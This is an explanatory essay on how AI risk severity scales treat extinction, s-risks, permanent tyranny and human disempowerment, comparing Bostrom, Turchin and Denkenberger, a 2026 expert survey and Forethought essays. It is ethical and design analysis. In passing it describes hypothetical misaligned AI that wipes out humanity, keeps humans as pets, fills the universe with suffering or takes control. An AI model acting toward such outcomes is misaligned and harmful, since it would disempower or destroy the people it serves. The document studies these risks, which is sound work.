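# Whether severity scales should rank some AI outcomes as worse than extinction

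## What a severity scale orders and what "worse than extinction" means

A severity scale grades harmful outcomes by how bad they are so that people can compare them. Hospitals grade injuries this way, and engineers grade accidents. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use such scales to compare harms as different as financial loss, cyberattacks and human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five grades, the highest starting at one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. On that scale, a disaster that kills two million people gets the same grade as one that kills everybody. Other scales make human extinction the top grade.

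Some philosophers and AI safety researchers argue that extinction should not be at the top of a severity scale. They think some futures with survivors would be worse, because great numbers of survivors would suffer terribly with no way out. Judging that claim requires separating several things that people often combine when they talk about how bad a disaster would be.

### Severity, scope and probability

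The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), describes the seriousness of a risk with three variables. Severity is how badly the outcome affects each individual it reaches. Scope is how many individuals it affects, and over how many generations. Probability is how likely the outcome is on current evidence. A fatal car crash has high severity but small scope. One more car on a crowded road has a wider scope because it delays many people, but its severity is so low that none of them notices.

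Death is not obviously the most severe outcome. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, measures severity by how bad an outcome would be for one individual, and suggests that inescapable torture for the rest of one's life is arguably worse than a fatal crash. He adds that many people think a battery-caged chicken's life is so bad that it would be better not to bring the bird into existence. In a footnote, Bostrom also allows for states much worse than death or nonexistence. He calls their severity "hellish" and then sets them aside.

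Severity scales usually grade severity and scope together. A threshold of one million deaths measures scope, since each of those deaths is as severe as a single death in a car crash. The name "severity scale" is harmless as long as readers remember that a grade can rise because more people suffer or because each person suffers more.

A severity scale grades how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and the outcome's likelihood enters the calculation afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper mostly about losing human control over AI, warns that people tend to dismiss unlikely events, although an unlikely event of very high severity can be just as worrying as a probable one.

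### Order and distance

A severity scale may only rank outcomes, or it may also measure how much worse one is than another. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, illustrated the difference by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes the order. Parfit believed that most people see the larger gap between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much larger, because only total destruction cuts off the rest of human history.

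When outcomes have different probabilities, it matters how much worse one is than another. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by how much worse it is than the good future it replaces. If a good future has a value of 100 and an empty one has a value of 0, a one per cent chance of the empty future carries an expected loss of 1. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a future of torment carries an expected loss of 0.02 if that future has a value of −100, and 1.01 if it has a value of −10,000. The three futures are in the same order in both cases, so the order alone is not enough to tell which danger has the larger expected loss.

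The zero in this example is a choice. The zero point of a value scale is where an outcome is neither good nor bad, and writers often assign it to a future with no one in it. A net negative future is one whose bad outweighs its good. If the zero point is the empty future, then a future is worse than an extinction that leaves nobody behind exactly when it is net negative. Because this comparison is between whole futures, a future can include a fate of hellish severity and still be better than extinction. One prisoner under endless torture in an otherwise happy galaxy has a fate worse than death, yet on most views the galaxy is still far better than an empty one.

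Ranking futures that contain both happiness and suffering also requires a suffering weight, which is the number of units of happiness needed to balance one equal unit of suffering. A weight of 1 counts them equally. Daniel imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If every quarter holds equally many lives of equal intensity, that universe is good on balance for anyone whose suffering weight is below 3 and bad on balance for anyone whose weight is above 3. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) calls this weight a normative exchange rate. It concludes that efforts to prevent extinction are good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future exceeds that rate. Some ethical views hold that no amount of happiness can balance the worst suffering, in which case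 the weight has no finite value.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and s-risk

Extinction means the death of all humans, whatever comes afterwards. Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so our species could change into something else, perhaps for the better, without that being a catastrophe in his terms. He also describes a bleaker case, in which machines without consciousness replace people and build a rich civilisation that nobody enjoys. A claim about extinction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether any successor minds remain and how they fare.

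The term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts permanent human disempowerment, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and extinction in this class. The class has no built-in order. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would judge relatively benign, and he grants that one existential catastrophe could be a benefit if it prevented a worse one.

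An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is by the older definition a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. Daniel's version also requires the suffering to be severe. A later definition, in the version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay last edited in 2019, requires suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the total suffering expected in the future. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) explains that expected suffering is the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability, and includes only suffering over which Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control.

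The later definition is narrower and depends on a forecast. An event could cause far more suffering than has occurred in all of the past and still fail to qualify, because the forecaster expects vastly more future suffering from other sources. That definition suits people deciding where to direct their effort. The older definition is easier to apply when ranking outcomes, since it compares an event with a fixed quantity, past suffering. It is also still in use, and *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) introduces the subject with it. Without a qualifier, the term "s-risk" has the older sense.

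An s-risk need not make the future net negative. Knutsson notes that the term generally covers mixed outcomes if they contain vast severe suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the extreme case of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. If the lives are equally intense, that future falls below the zero point only if suffering is weighted more than ten billion times as heavily as happiness. The event is still an s-risk, but hardly an existential catastrophe. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, notes that whether an s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what "potential" means. Someone who thinks a cosmic future has value only if it is free of severe suffering will count every s-risk as an existential risk by definition.

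The relation between s-risk and extinction is simpler, because whether all humans have died is a matter of fact. An outcome can be an s-risk, an extinction, both or neither, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* gives an example of each. LessWrong is a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. All four examples involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

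| | All humans die | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering on an astronomical scale** | The AI wipes out humanity, then simulates many alien civilisations whose members suffer | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No such suffering** | The AI wipes out humanity | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth but causes no immense suffering |

A severity scale based only on human deaths gives both outcomes in the left-hand column the same score, although one of them contains whole civilisations in misery. It might give the outcome at the top right no score at all.

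### Four test outcomes

People who argue about the ranking often have different futures in mind. Defining four outcomes and labeling each with a letter makes it easier to see where they disagree.

- E is painless extinction with no successors. Every human dies without pain, and no other mind takes their place.
- D is permanent human powerlessness in comfort. People live pleasant lives, AI systems make every decision of consequence, and nobody can ever change the arrangement.
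- T is a permanent, miserable worldwide tyranny over ten billion people.
- S is a future with vast numbers of digital minds in torment and no comparable happiness to offset it. Humans may or may not survive in it.

A digital mind is a computer system that can have experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether any computer system can. How AI could bring about S or T is a separate subject.

E is defined as painless so that the last generation's suffering does not affect the comparison. This leaves the loss to the people who die and the absence of everyone who would have come after them.

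D and T are both cases of lock-in, a state of the world that its inhabitants cannot reverse. D is an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost nearly all its potential, but most people would presumably still prefer it to E. The ranking doesn't show how much better D is. If the best future is worth 100 and the lives of D's comfortable captives have a total value of 1, then D ranks above E but is very close to it in value.

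D and T also show that some descriptions of catastrophe leave out how people feel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes humanity's state after a disaster by its biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. The three need not share a scale, and the paper does not offer them as a measure of severity. D and T could be nearly alike on all three, with everybody alive, civilisation functioning and almost nobody in control of their own life, even though people feel differently in each.

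T and S differ mainly in scope. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, as Parfit supposed, T amounts to 10¹⁹ person-years of misery, or 10¹⁷ lifetimes of a century each. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so T would involve about a million times as much suffering as humans have experienced to date and would count as an s-risk. Whether it would still count is less clear if one includes the wild animals that have suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

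S could be far larger. Bostrom cites a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ years of experience that a future civilisation could produce by emulating human brains on computers. He is describing good lives, but the same hardware could run bad ones. If a billionth of that capacity were used for torment, S would contain 10⁴⁵ years of it, or 10²⁶ times as much as T. If an S of this size has a probability of one in a trillion, expected future suffering is at least 10³³ years. T is a negligible share of that, so it fails the later definition of an s-risk. The people in T are no better off as a result, and each of them may fare as badly as any mind in S.

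S also raises a difficulty about whose harm counts. None of the ten areas of harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* directly covered harm to AI systems. Under its guidance, experts rating risks to AI welfare were to adapt the column for human and civil rights.

### Three separate questions

Whether S or T is worse than E is a value judgement that depends on how much weight suffering gets, how bad a life must be to be worse than nonexistence, and whether the absence of future good lives is a loss at all. The answer may differ for S and T. Many people who live under cruel governments still want to live, so somebody could reasonably judge S worse than E and T better. Knutsson observes that even the word "disaster" involves a value judgement, so he writes of "purported" disasters, including extinction.

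Whether a scale should include outcomes worse than E is a design question. Someone can believe that S is worse than E and still see no use for such a grade in an expert survey with a five-year horizon, like the one behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Someone with no settled view about S may still want the grade, because ending the scale at extinction rules out worse outcomes for all its users without argument. Another option is to avoid a single scale altogether. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and does not place them on a linear scale of damage.

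Ranking some outcomes as worse than extinction does not settle what people should work on. Daniel, who works on s-risks himself, rejects the argument that preventing them is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. He holds that, on nearly any set of values, priorities also depend on how probable a risk is, how far effort can reduce it and how many people are already working on it. DiGiovanni likewise bases the case for such work on further premises, including that people can predictably influence the distant future, and concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

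It still matters which danger someone works on, however, because some measures reduce one and barely affect the other. Daniel gives the toy example of an AI that by default shuts itself down after a thousand years, which would do little against extinction but would prevent suffering that lasts longer than that. Disaster shelters do the opposite, since they may keep humanity alive without improving the future in which it survives. A person who ranks E as the worst outcome could still decide to work on S because hardly anyone else does.

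## How existing scales treat outcomes worse than extinction

Published scales rarely have a grade for anything worse than extinction. The closest is a bracketed word at the end of an axis that Bostrom drew in 2013. Without such a grade, a future of mass suffering may share a grade with extinction, rank below it, or get no grade. The four test outcomes help show which happens on a given scale: painless extinction (E), comfortable powerlessness (D), a permanent and miserable tyranny (T), and a future full of digital minds in torment (S).

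People who think S is far worse than E cannot express that on a scale that gives both the same grade, and a scale that merges E and T creates the same problem for people who think E is far worse than T.

### Bostrom's 2002 grid

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly each person fares. He used three sizes of group (personal, local and global) and two levels of what he then called intensity (endurable and terminal). People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either annihilates its victims or permanently leaves them with far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, his examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a whole people, they are genocide and permanent enslavement. He defined existential risks as those that are both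 global and terminal.

All four test outcomes belong in that square, so the grid does not distinguish between them. E annihilates humanity, and T resembles permanent enslavement. D belongs there despite its comfort because the definition depends on the life people aspire to, and people who can never again make an important decision have lost much of that. S counts because "global" in Bostrom's sense covers humanity and its successors. If the suffering minds were not our successors, for example if they were simulated aliens, only the fate of the humans would put the outcome in the square.

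X differs from the square beside it in whether humanity can recover. Bostrom puts a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade among the endurable global risks, though he says it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. If the same empire lasted forever, it would be T.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into the technologically enhanced civilisation that he calls posthuman. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", it arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value. The classes describe how the future goes wrong, and he does not rank them by badness. Within each class he lists scenarios roughly in order of probability.

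In Bostrom's classification, E is a bang, and a repressive totalitarian world government like the one in T is a shriek. D is probably a shriek too, since a footnote gives that label to a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, provided the superintelligence itself counts as posthuman. S most resembles Bostrom's scenario in which a human mind copied onto a computer makes itself ever more intelligent and takes over the world. The future may then reflect one egoist's preferences, which "in a worst case scenario would be worse than worthless". Bostrom says this in a parenthesis but still classifies the scenario as a shriek. The definition of a shriek mentions only how little good the future achieves, so it covers both a future with a little happiness and a future of pure torment.

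Another passage shows why he could stop there. Bostrom considers whether people might one day become "illuminated" and choose to die out. He grants that this would be no disaster if nonexistence really were preferable, a view that Greek myth gives to Silenus and that the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer defended. He says the definition of a bang implicitly assumes that it is not worse to be alive. Most people would grant that assumption about human life as it is now. But it is false by design in S, and arguably in T, so a classification that depends on it cannot compare those futures with E.

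### The word in brackets

Bostrom's 2013 paper uses a finer grid that rates harms by severity and scope. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (reaching many generations) or pan-generational (reaching all or almost all future generations). A harm is crushing if it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, so a fatal car crash and a genocide have the same severity but differ in scope. Existential risks are at least crushing in severity and at least pan-generational in scope.

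Each axis then continues with a word in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity, both explained in note 6. A risk of cosmic scope would destroy the potential of the whole reachable part of the universe to produce intelligent beings. He uses "hellish" for the fates worse than death that he sets aside, such as horrible incurable diseases. He is cautious about these states, saying that only some theories of value recognise them and that one could "in principle" extend the axis to cover them.

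The position of the bracketed column matters, however, because Bostrom treats risks of equal probability as more serious the further they lie towards the upper right of the grid. E is crushing and S is hellish, so anybody who uses the bracketed column has to rank S as worse than E. Without that column, both fall in the existential region, which begins at crushing and has no upper limit, and neither ranks above the other.

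D fits the grid less well than it fitted the older one. Its people live pleasantly and suffer no drastic drop in quality of life, so D does not strictly meet the definition of crushing. It is still an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost most of its potential. Bostrom settles such cases by treating every kind of existential catastrophe as crushing. Besides extinction, he names permanent stagnation, in which humanity never gets close to the greatest feasible technological power; "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches that level but achieves only a small part of the possible value; and "subsequent ruination", in which a good start goes permanently wrong. D and T could be either stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how advanced their technology is.

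S would normally count as a flawed realisation, although Bostrom's examples of that class are milder than S. They include a rich civilisation of unconscious machines, minds far less happy than they could have been, and happy minds in a future that lacks something else important. The bleakest example, a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with great technology it does not use, is closer to T than to S.

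Bostrom calls the kinds of catastrophe that leave survivors "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because he measures each by the value that humanity fails to reach. Whether this is right about S depends on how bad S is. If a good future is worth 100 and an empty one 0, as before, extinction loses 100. An S worth −100 loses 200, which is arguably comparable, but an S worth −10,000 loses 10,100, which is not. The paper's simplifying assumptions make the milder case the natural one to assume, since Bostrom supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value.

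Bostrom's advice also treats extinction and worse outcomes alike. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If a safety measure turned a one per cent chance of extinction into a one per cent chance of something worse, nothing would have changed under this rule, because the chance of an OK outcome would be the same. Bostrom offers maxipok as an aid to setting priorities, not as an absolute principle, so he could make an exception here, but the rule itself gives no reason for one.

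Bostrom's case against maximin, a rival rule that recommends the action with the best worst case, relies even more directly on extinction being the worst outcome. He objects that because extinction is always possible, maximin would have everybody choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is near, so humanity ought to start partying. That follows only if extinction is the worst case. If a worse outcome is possible, people following maximin should guard against that outcome instead. Maximin may still be a bad rule because it ignores probability, but this objection to it fails.

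### What became of the bracket

The word "hellish" also appears in the scale that Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) designed for the public, policymakers and experts in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*. They redrew Bostrom's chart with human extinction at the centre and labelled the levels of severity "endurable", "killing" and "hellish (worse than death)", which makes hellish severity a full category.

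The scale that follows the chart has no category for outcomes worse than extinction. It is modelled on the Torino scale for asteroid impacts and has six colours. The colour depends mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next 100 years, so the scale grades likelihood more than severity. White means less than 0.00001 per cent. Green, yellow and orange each cover a hundredfold range above that, red means 10 per cent or more, and purple marks an imminent danger. Each colour goes with a level of effort, from doing nothing to putting the economy on a war footing. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, full-scale nuclear war orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

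The scale includes catastrophes smaller than extinction because they might lead to it. Turchin and Denkenberger put that chance at no less than one in a hundred for any global catastrophe and one in ten for a collapse of civilisation. A second version of the scale adds the end of all life on Earth and the end of every civilisation in the visible universe. These rank as worse than human extinction only because they destroy more. This ranking makes sense only if whatever else dies was worth having. Someone who thinks wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life might reverse part of it.

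Turchin and Denkenberger describe s-risks as "collective infinite suffering", which is much more demanding than the usual definition and would exclude T, whose suffering is vast but finite. They then call s-risks generally out of scope because they think suffering and lost potential are too hard to define and measure. Ageing, they say, might count as one of the worst forms of both. This reason has some force, since the death of all humans is a clearer event than the loss of their potential. But it leaves D, T and S with no settled place on the scale. If the probability of extinction alone decided the colour, a world certain to end up as T, with no danger of extinction, would be white. Experts may agree to move a risk up or down for its severity, but the scale has no rule for how far to move this one.

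S can fall outside the scale even if every biological human dies. Turchin and Denkenberger define extinction as the absence of future generations, and they count people who live on as computer emulations of their brains among those generations. A future of emulated people in torment is therefore not extinction in their sense, although it would be extinction with successor minds remaining under the definition used here.

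By 2025 the bracketed "hellish" category was getting even less explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is part of a textbook on AI safety and reproduces Bostrom's grid. Its caption defines only imperceptible, endurable and crushing severity, in nearly his words. Bostrom's own caption also stops at crushing, but he explains "hellish" in note 6, and the textbook's caption has no counterpart to that note.

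Grey and Segerie grade severity by how many people a harm reaches and whether humanity can recover. The lower levels cover individual and local harms, such as car crashes and biased hiring. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, as Europe recovered from the Black Death. Existential risks, the top level, are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. E, D and T all fit that definition, so the scale does not distinguish between them.

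S appears in an optional note, which describes s-risks as a special class of existential risks that could involve trillions of sentient beings, and contrasts them with extinction, which ends all experience. This puts S in the top level with the others but leaves open whether it is worse. It also overstates the overlap between s-risks and existential risks, because an s-risk can occur in a future that is very good on the whole. A neighbouring optional note covers people who are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Many of the people in D might feel that way.

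### A survey with a very wide top level

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* takes its severity levels mainly from a framework for AI harms by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. It does not build on Bostrom's grid. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

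The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how much harm they expected by September 2030. They did this once for a world that adds no new safeguards against AI and once for a world that adopts pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

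The levels have written descriptions in ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, rights, democracy and privacy. Under physical harm, the catastrophic level is defined as "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity". E therefore gets the same grade as a disaster that kills a million people, although extinction today would kill about 8,000 times as many. T also counts as catastrophic under several descriptions, including "authoritarian lock-in", the complete abolition of rights and a total surveillance state. D probably counts as catastrophic too, as a global collapse of democracy.

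The researchers concede that descriptions at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Even then, lock-in would count for much less than extinction, and its rating would not change because it is already at the scale's highest level. They write that reaching a consensus on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

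Some of the descriptions also put outcomes in a doubtful order. Severe injuries without loss of life are level 2, "minor", while a handful of casualties are level 3. Unless "casualties" includes the injured, a world whose rulers torture everybody but keep them alive would get a lower grade for physical harm than a single death, though its loss of rights would still make it catastrophic overall. Across areas, a global loss of privacy (level 5) ranks above 900,000 deaths (level 4), which few people would defend.

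The five-year horizon causes another problem for T, which puts "authoritarian takeover" at level 4 and "authoritarian lock-in" at level 5. People could observe a takeover by 2030, but whether the regime will last forever depends on what happens much later. The experts would have to make a second, far longer forecast to decide which level applied.

The survey does not directly cover S. If its onset killed a million people, those deaths would make it catastrophic, but the torment of the digital minds would not raise the grade. The survey asked about AI welfare, and 48 experts claimed knowledge of it. Many struggled to fit harm to AI systems into columns about people, and when asked who was responsible, they disagreed about whether the question concerned harm to AI systems or to humans. The researchers left these ratings out of the main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement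 that the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals too.

The scales compare as follows.

| Scale | E | D | T | S | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Global and terminal | Global and terminal | Global and terminal | Global and terminal | Merges all four |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential, crushing | Existential, though life is pleasant | Existential, crushing or hellish | Existential, hellish if the bracket applies | Merges all four unless the reader uses the bracket |
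| Turchin and Denkenberger | Colour set by probability | No clear place | No clear place | Out of scope | Leaves out D, T and S |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Existential | Existential | Existential | Existential, in an optional note | Merges all four |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic | Probably catastrophic | Catastrophic | Counts only through harm to humans | Merges E, D and T with far smaller disasters and leaves out the suffering in S |

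These choices affect how to read the survey's results. With no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0, the centralisation of power at 18.0 and competitive dynamics, such as a race between AI developers, at 16.6. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

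The 21.5 per cent covers every outcome from the catastrophic threshold upwards, and the survey did not ask the experts how much of it they would assign to E or T. None of these percentages is a probability of extinction or near-extinction. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 lower, at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap, and the researchers note that one tournament required 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

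MIT publishes the results on a web page, *AI Priority Risk View*. By default, the risks are sorted by a figure labeled there as the percentage of experts who chose "Catastrophic", although the experts actually divided their percentage points among all five severity levels. Readers can switch to the average severity or the full spread of answers. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average, 3.49 out of 5, but differ by about five percentage points in the default view.

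The page has no setting that separates outcomes within the catastrophic level. If the experts gave one risk a 15 per cent chance of killing two million people and another a 15 per cent chance of establishing T, the two would have bars of equal length in the default view. Policymakers using that view to set priorities would have no reason to favour preventing one over the other.

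## The case for keeping extinction at the top

People who defend ending a severity scale at extinction point to the future that extinction would prevent, the chance that survivors of almost any other disaster might recover, and the interests of the people who would die. Some also want the scale to end at something observers can count, which is a reason based on the scale's design rather than on how bad the outcomes are.

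### The future that extinction cancels

Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone is the usual starting point. He saw the larger gap between the two wars, but guessed that most people would see it between peace and the smaller war. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, reports that a later study confirmed his guess. Today the smaller war would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, and they could rebuild. Extinction would prevent the rest of humanity's possible history, which Parfit compared to a single day of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

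Bostrom calculated in a 2013 paper that if a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. A war that kills 99 percent of people today would kill about eight billion. A war that kills everyone would also kill the remaining 80 million and prevent those 10¹⁶ lives, a loss about a million times as large. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. This estimate is cautious because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

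The comparison assumes that the survivors of the smaller war recover. If they recover only with probability *r*, the smaller war eliminates (1 − *r*) × 10¹⁶ future lives on average, and the total war eliminates a further *r* × 10¹⁶. The second loss is larger only if *r* is above one half. Suppose a collapse of civilisation has a one-in-ten chance of leading to extinction, which is Turchin and Denkenberger's minimum, and every other collapse ends in full recovery. Parfit is then still right that the gap between the two wars is larger than the gap between peace and the smaller war, but it is nine times as large rather than a million times.

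Much of this case does not depend on adding up happy lives. Bostrom also suggests that people are custodians of what their ancestors built and have a duty to hand it on. E would make that impossible. T is harder to judge on this view, because there would still be people to inherit, but their rulers would decide what they receive.

### What the argument assumes

These figures measure how much would be lost to extinction if the lives it prevents would have been good. Ranking extinction as the worst outcome also requires Bostrom's simplifying assumption that people's lives usually have significant positive value. If lives are good on average, every large future is worth more than an empty one, and extinction stays at the top of the severity scale. If they are bad on average, a future with the same 10¹⁶ lives is worse than extinction, even for someone who gives suffering no special weight.

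There are decent grounds for assuming that extinction is the worst outcome. Most people are glad to be alive, and people who gain wealth and knowledge generally use them to reduce their own suffering. Few people want suffering for its own sake. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related point in a footnote to *Better Futures* (2025), a collection of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Although he tentatively estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness, he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering), partly because s-risks seem hard to reduce.

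The assumption is only about people, however, and they are outnumbered by the creatures whose lives they control. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) says that farming gives tens of billions of animals a life of misery every year, and that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. It does not claim that the world is worse than an empty one. But its example is a reason not to judge the value of a whole future by how its most powerful inhabitants feel, especially if most of its minds are digital.

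The argument also depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Beckstead argues that the importance of preventing extinction depends on this, and on whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the one before. Someone who thinks a thousand good centuries are nearly as valuable as ten million will still want to prevent extinction, but will give the 10¹⁶ figure much less weight.

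### Bostrom's top grade is a class

Bostrom puts existential catastrophe as a whole, rather than extinction alone, at the top, including the kinds that leave survivors. This is reasonable in terms of lost potential, because D loses almost as much as E.

Bostrom departs further from ranking extinction strictly at the top when he grants that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. If an asteroid killed everybody painlessly a year before an AI would have brought about S, it would cause an existential catastrophe that, by Bostrom's concession, might also be beneficial. Someone who held that extinction was strictly the worst outcome would have to deny this.

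Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome" has no separate place for outcomes worse than extinction. He has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) turns this into a more precise claim called Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures lie in one cluster near zero or another at a high positive value, and that nothing people do can move the future outside those clusters. If that is true, the only thing worth changing is the chance of landing in the good cluster.

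The paper opposes the rule with an example. Terrorists have gained weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to 0. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. To compare the two effects, the paper divides the impact of an action into two parts:

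ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Suppose K₀ is 100 and terrorism is the only existential risk. The government then adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5 by making the future worse. The net effect is −4, yet someone following Bostrom's rule would choose the government.

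This is a good objection to the rule, but it leaves extinction at the bottom of the value scale. The formula counts every existential catastrophe as zero, so, like the rule, it gives no reason to prefer E to S. Dichotomy gives no reason either, since it has no cluster of futures far below zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* comes close to giving one when it considers a dictator with permanent control of the world, who could create anything from a maximally good society to a maximally bad one.

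### How good survival is likely to be

The lost-potential argument also depends on how good the future would be if humanity avoided extinction. Bostrom's figures describe what humanity could achieve, but several of Forethought's essays argue that it is likely to achieve much less.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, from Flourishing, the average value of the future if people do avoid it. He puts Surviving above 80 per cent and Flourishing below 10 per cent of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10, removing all risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. MacAskill was more pessimistic in an earlier book,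 where, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he wrote that the future would achieve less than 1 per cent of its possible value on average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the low figure with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because one low factor makes the whole product low, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others has only about 0.034. Real factors may not be independent, and nobody knows how many there are, so the model shows how a rich and apparently successful civilisation could lose most of its possible value, but not that it would.

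These low estimates make extinction a smaller loss, because the future it cancels is worth less. If extinction is valued at zero and the surviving future at 100, ending up in a future worth −10 is a loss only 10 per cent greater than extinction. If the surviving future is worth only 10, that loss is twice as great as extinction. The less people expect the surviving future to be worth, the less they can rely on lost potential to keep extinction near the top of the scale.

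The Better Futures essays nevertheless set extinction at zero and hardly discuss anything worse. Their toy model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so no outcome can score below extinction. Moorhouse said in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they consider such futures neither negligible nor very unlikely. The essays are therefore not evidence that extinction is the worst outcome.

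### Recovery and lock-in

People can recover from a terrible regime but not from extinction. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, ranked nuclear war as significantly worse than Soviet domination. He argued that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely by a similar amount. One reason to accept his ranking is that domination can end, as Soviet rule in Eastern Europe did a few years later.

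Even a small chance of recovery makes a large difference. A worldwide tyranny with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would last a century on average, which is one ten-millionth of the billion years Bostrom assumes. If life afterwards were as good as it would have been anyway, humanity would lose hardly any of its potential, though the century would be no less horrible for the people who lived through it.

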